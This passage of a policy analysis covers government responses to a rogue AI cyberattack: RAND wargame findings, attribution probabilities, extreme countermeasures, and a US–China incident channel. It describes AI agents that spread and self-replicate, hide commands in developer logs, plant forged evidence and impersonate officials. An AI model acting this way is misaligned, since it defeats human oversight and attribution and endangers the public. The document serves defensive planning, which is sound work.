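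| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

A government that doesn't know whether China or an AI is behind an attack can hardly mobilise its forces around Taiwan and ask Beijing for close technical cooperation in the same week. Mobilising would antagonise a country whose help it urgently needs if the attacker is an AI, while cooperating might reveal its defences to the attacker if it is China.

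How sure would leaders have to be before they confronted China? Suppose that wrongly confronting China would do ten times as much harm as wrongly cooperating with it. If *p* is the probability that China is responsible, confrontation is the better choice only when

*p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 10/11, or about 91%.

The factor of ten is invented, and real leaders might act on much less. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

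At level 1, evidence could make leaders sure enough. Suppose investigators begin with a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that an AI is. They then find a hacking tool that would turn up in 80% of Chinese attacks but only 10% of attacks by stray agents. The probability that China is responsible rises to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 92%.

A level 2 system could plant the tool. If it did so in 80% of its attacks, investigators would be equally likely to find the tool whoever was responsible, so the probability would stay at 60%. They would then need evidence that the AI could not easily forge. The developer's log is an obvious candidate, but some agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised commands in their logs.

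An attack by an AI also raises questions that rarely come up with human hackers. Suppose the agents use a freely downloadable Chinese model and run on servers in Virginia, in an account opened with a stolen American card. Investigators could trace the model to China and the servers to the United States without learning whether anyone ordered the attack. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted ways to find out who made or owned the agents and, separately, whether the attack was deliberate. A Chinese company that had been careless with its model might owe compensation, but treating its carelessness as an act of war would be a serious mistake.

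The exercise probably underestimated how long attribution takes, since the players got their answer after a week. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, and the US government took about four months to name the Russian agency behind SolarWinds. A week is plausible if a developer recognises its own model, but otherwise leaders may have to choose a response while they still have several suspects.

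### What to do before anyone knows

Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military systems, including command and communications, and to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

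Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, which slightly understates their drawbacks. Isolating a data centre cuts off its legitimate customers, perhaps including a hospital. If the United States suddenly tightens security around its military communications, China may wonder whether it is preparing to strike. Still, these steps are much easier to reverse than a military mobilisation, and leaders could explain them to China in advance.

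Players were much less sure how to carry the steps out. They wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure first but did not know what it was, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list covers large parts of the economy, so it is little help in choosing a particular pumping station. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines on a large scale, because it would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made and ran them, including foreign ones. Some players thought off switches would have to be physical, because a compromised robot might ignore a command. Players in two runs worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

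Players wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them quickly, but many pointed out that the people with the expertise to do this mostly work for private companies. Players also had no good way to counterattack, no backup systems for finance, food and health care, and no rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. They feared that other states would take advantage of the crisis. In one run, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet services they planned to use to organise the response.

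In the two runs where the public's role came up, players disagreed about it. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. They agreed only that the government would need to communicate well, whichever policy it chose.

Many players concluded that current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response to an AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible. They wanted a detailed plan before the crisis because they did not think the United States had done the necessary work. This supports planning in advance, but it also suggests that a plan would have to take effect before the second half of the story.

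### How much the exercise can show

Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials. Eleven of these officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. A finding from "all four runs" therefore does not mean that four groups of experienced officials reached the same conclusion independently. The groups also followed the same script, with small changes that RAND made between runs.

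Every participant played an American official, so the exercise could not show whether the Chinese government or a developer would cooperate, or how quickly. The players could decide that China's help was vital without having to get it. They also knew that no one would die if they were wrong, and a two-hour exercise is too short for fatigue, press leaks or disputes between departments to do much damage.

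The players' pessimism about stopping a rogue AI depends heavily on RAND's scenario, in which the agents had already spread around the world and the players had no chance to contain them early. Their judgement is evidence of how current and former officials see their position after early containment has failed, but not of how often early containment would fail.

The finding about attribution is more robust because in many other scenarios, too, a government could not treat the same country as both an enemy and a partner. RAND planned to run the exercise again with changes, such as letting players analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing the two versions would be a better test of how much attribution helps than asking players whether they want it.

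### Measures of last resort

In the second half of the exercise, players suggested responses to the AI ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, examined the extreme end of this range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered three measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could, at least in theory, take alone at short notice.

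The most violent is to explode nuclear warheads in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics and power networks on the ground without a blast there. Vermeer argues that it would make sense only if four assumptions were true:

- **The pulse damages the equipment that the AI needs.** Nobody can be sure of this without trying it, and the buildings that house large computing facilities would shield the machines inside.
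- **There are enough suitable weapons.** By his rough estimate, strongly affecting just a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.
- **The AI suffers more than people do.** An AI that restored itself from backups would face people who had just crippled their own electricity and communications.
- **Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.** Without a warning that they believed, the launch would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

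A worldwide internet shutdown would be less destructive but still very harmful. Governments could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. This might stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. But the internet has many owners and alternative routes, so the shutdown would probably be incomplete. It would also interrupt essential services and cut off many of the people trying to respond.

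The remaining option is to release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. This could be more selective than a pulse or a shutdown, but Vermeer considers it speculative, and people might lose control of the second AI too. The defenders would also have to be confident that it could beat a system that had already beaten their other defences.

Partial success is worth less than it sounds when an opponent can copy itself. Suppose a measure destroys 99% of the copies, and the survivors then double in number every day. They would be back to their original number after

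log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 days.

Destroying 99.99% would give people about 13 days, only a week more. The extra week could be valuable if engineers used it to repair the weaknesses that had let the AI spread. Otherwise, the destruction would cause enormous damage and gain only a short pause.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Countries should therefore coordinate in advance and, above all, prevent that situation. His study is preliminary and makes severe assumptions: that the AI threatens humanity, can survive without human maintenance, and has spread around the world or soon will. Such an AI would be near the top of level 2 or at level 3.

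He also deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His conclusion therefore has little bearing on an AI that still depends on a limited number of sites. It raises more concern about Gruetzemacher's plans for the most severe class of incident. The two men's work is not fully independent, since Gruetzemacher reviewed the paper for RAND.

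### A channel to Beijing

All three measures would affect other countries, and two of them could look like an attack. Players in all four runs of the exercise wanted a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, set up before a crisis so that both sides could become familiar with the danger.

The two governments have since agreed to create something similar. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text refers to super intelligence and the Chinese one to AI, but they otherwise describe much the same arrangement. Negotiators had discussed AI alongside trade a few days before the agreement, as China Daily's *Chinese,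 US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.

Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His wording suggests the channel was still a plan. He also expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

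Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It could reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by itself, but it would not help anyone trace a stray agent or close its accounts.

For an AI incident channel between the US and China to work, each country would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

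Company reporting matters more than the speed of the channel. In the Medicare case, the Australian government reportedly heard the news only after 84 days, so a hotline that saved one day would have made little difference. Without a general US reporting rule, the channel would for now depend largely on what companies choose to tell their government.

Experts differ on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks the leaders themselves should talk quickly if an incident affects the control of nuclear weapons.

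The lower threshold is probably better for a new channel. Even if all of the roughly 30 cases TechRadar mentioned had affected China, officials would have handled only about two a week from July to October. They would have learned whom to call and which details were useful while little was at stake. If the channel were reserved for disasters, officials might not use it for a real case until a disaster was under way.

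### Why a warning may not convince

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network. The US government truthfully tells China that the intrusion was an accident, but it would say the same thing if its spies had done it.

If Chinese officials initially think that an accident and espionage are equally likely, and a spying government would send the same message 90% of the time, the message raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to

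0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

A more useful message would include information that spies would be reluctant to reveal. The United States could warn the hospital before anyone there noticed the intrusion, and list the passwords the agent had taken and the addresses of the servers it was using. If an honest government would do all this half the time and a spying one only 5% of the time, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

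However, these details may reveal how an American company monitors its models, or which weaknesses the agent found. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could agree in advance to exchange a short list of facts, such as times, addresses and stolen credentials, and leave out the model's weights and most of its transcript. OpenAI and Hugging Face used little more than such facts to match their cases.

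Political tension could also close the channel when it was needed. The American and Chinese militaries have held regular talks on safety at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement. The talks stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. A suspected Chinese attack would cause far more tension than the visit did.

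The precedent is only partly discouraging, because stopping a scheduled meeting is less serious than refusing to answer an urgent warning about one's own hospitals. The United States and China can also evidently keep talking through an ordinary trade dispute. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, but military officers from the two countries still met in Shanghai that week to discuss maritime safety. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also reports that a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

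Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the countries could use the channel to pass on warnings, but it would not become a joint command. That might be enough at level 1, when each country can usually stop the agents on its own territory once it knows where they are.

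### Allied agencies and AI institutes

The United States has closer partners than China, including the four countries whose cyber agencies helped write the joint guidance on AI agents. That guidance, which CISA (2026) announced in May, advises organisations to use several layers of defence, manage identities carefully and monitor agents continuously.

This advice is for preventing an incident and does not assign tasks to the five countries during one. But agencies that have agreed on how AI agents can go wrong will have less to explain to each other in an emergency.

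AI institutes such as UK AISI and CAISSI are the closest thing governments have to the technical teams players wanted. An institute may be able to say that an attack resembles behaviour it has seen in tests, but this resemblance is weaker evidence than a matching session in the developer's logs.

The table gives a rough estimate of what each could do in the first day of a level 1 incident. The estimate is based partly on how they performed in earlier cases, since none has yet faced a large AI attack.

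| Who | What they could probably do within a day | What would probably take longer |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel, once it has staff | Pass on a warning, the addresses of suspicious servers and a request to freeze them | Convince the other side that the attack was an accident |
| Allied cyber agencies | Tell each other what to look for and warn organisations at home. CISA could also order civilian federal agencies to start checking their systems | Get private companies in several countries to act, and confirm that the agents are gone |
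| AI institutes | Lend experts, compare the attack with earlier tests and stop any tests of their own that are involved, as UK AISI did | Go through all the transcripts and explain why the agents acted |

At level 2, all of these partners would have to check whether a message came from its named sender. An AI that could imitate an official might tell Beijing that an American attack was an accident, or tell Washington that an accident was a Chinese attack. A false warning could do more harm than no warning. Governments could sign their messages cryptographically, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did. They could exchange the keys in person before they needed them, and keep them on machines that no AI agent can reach.
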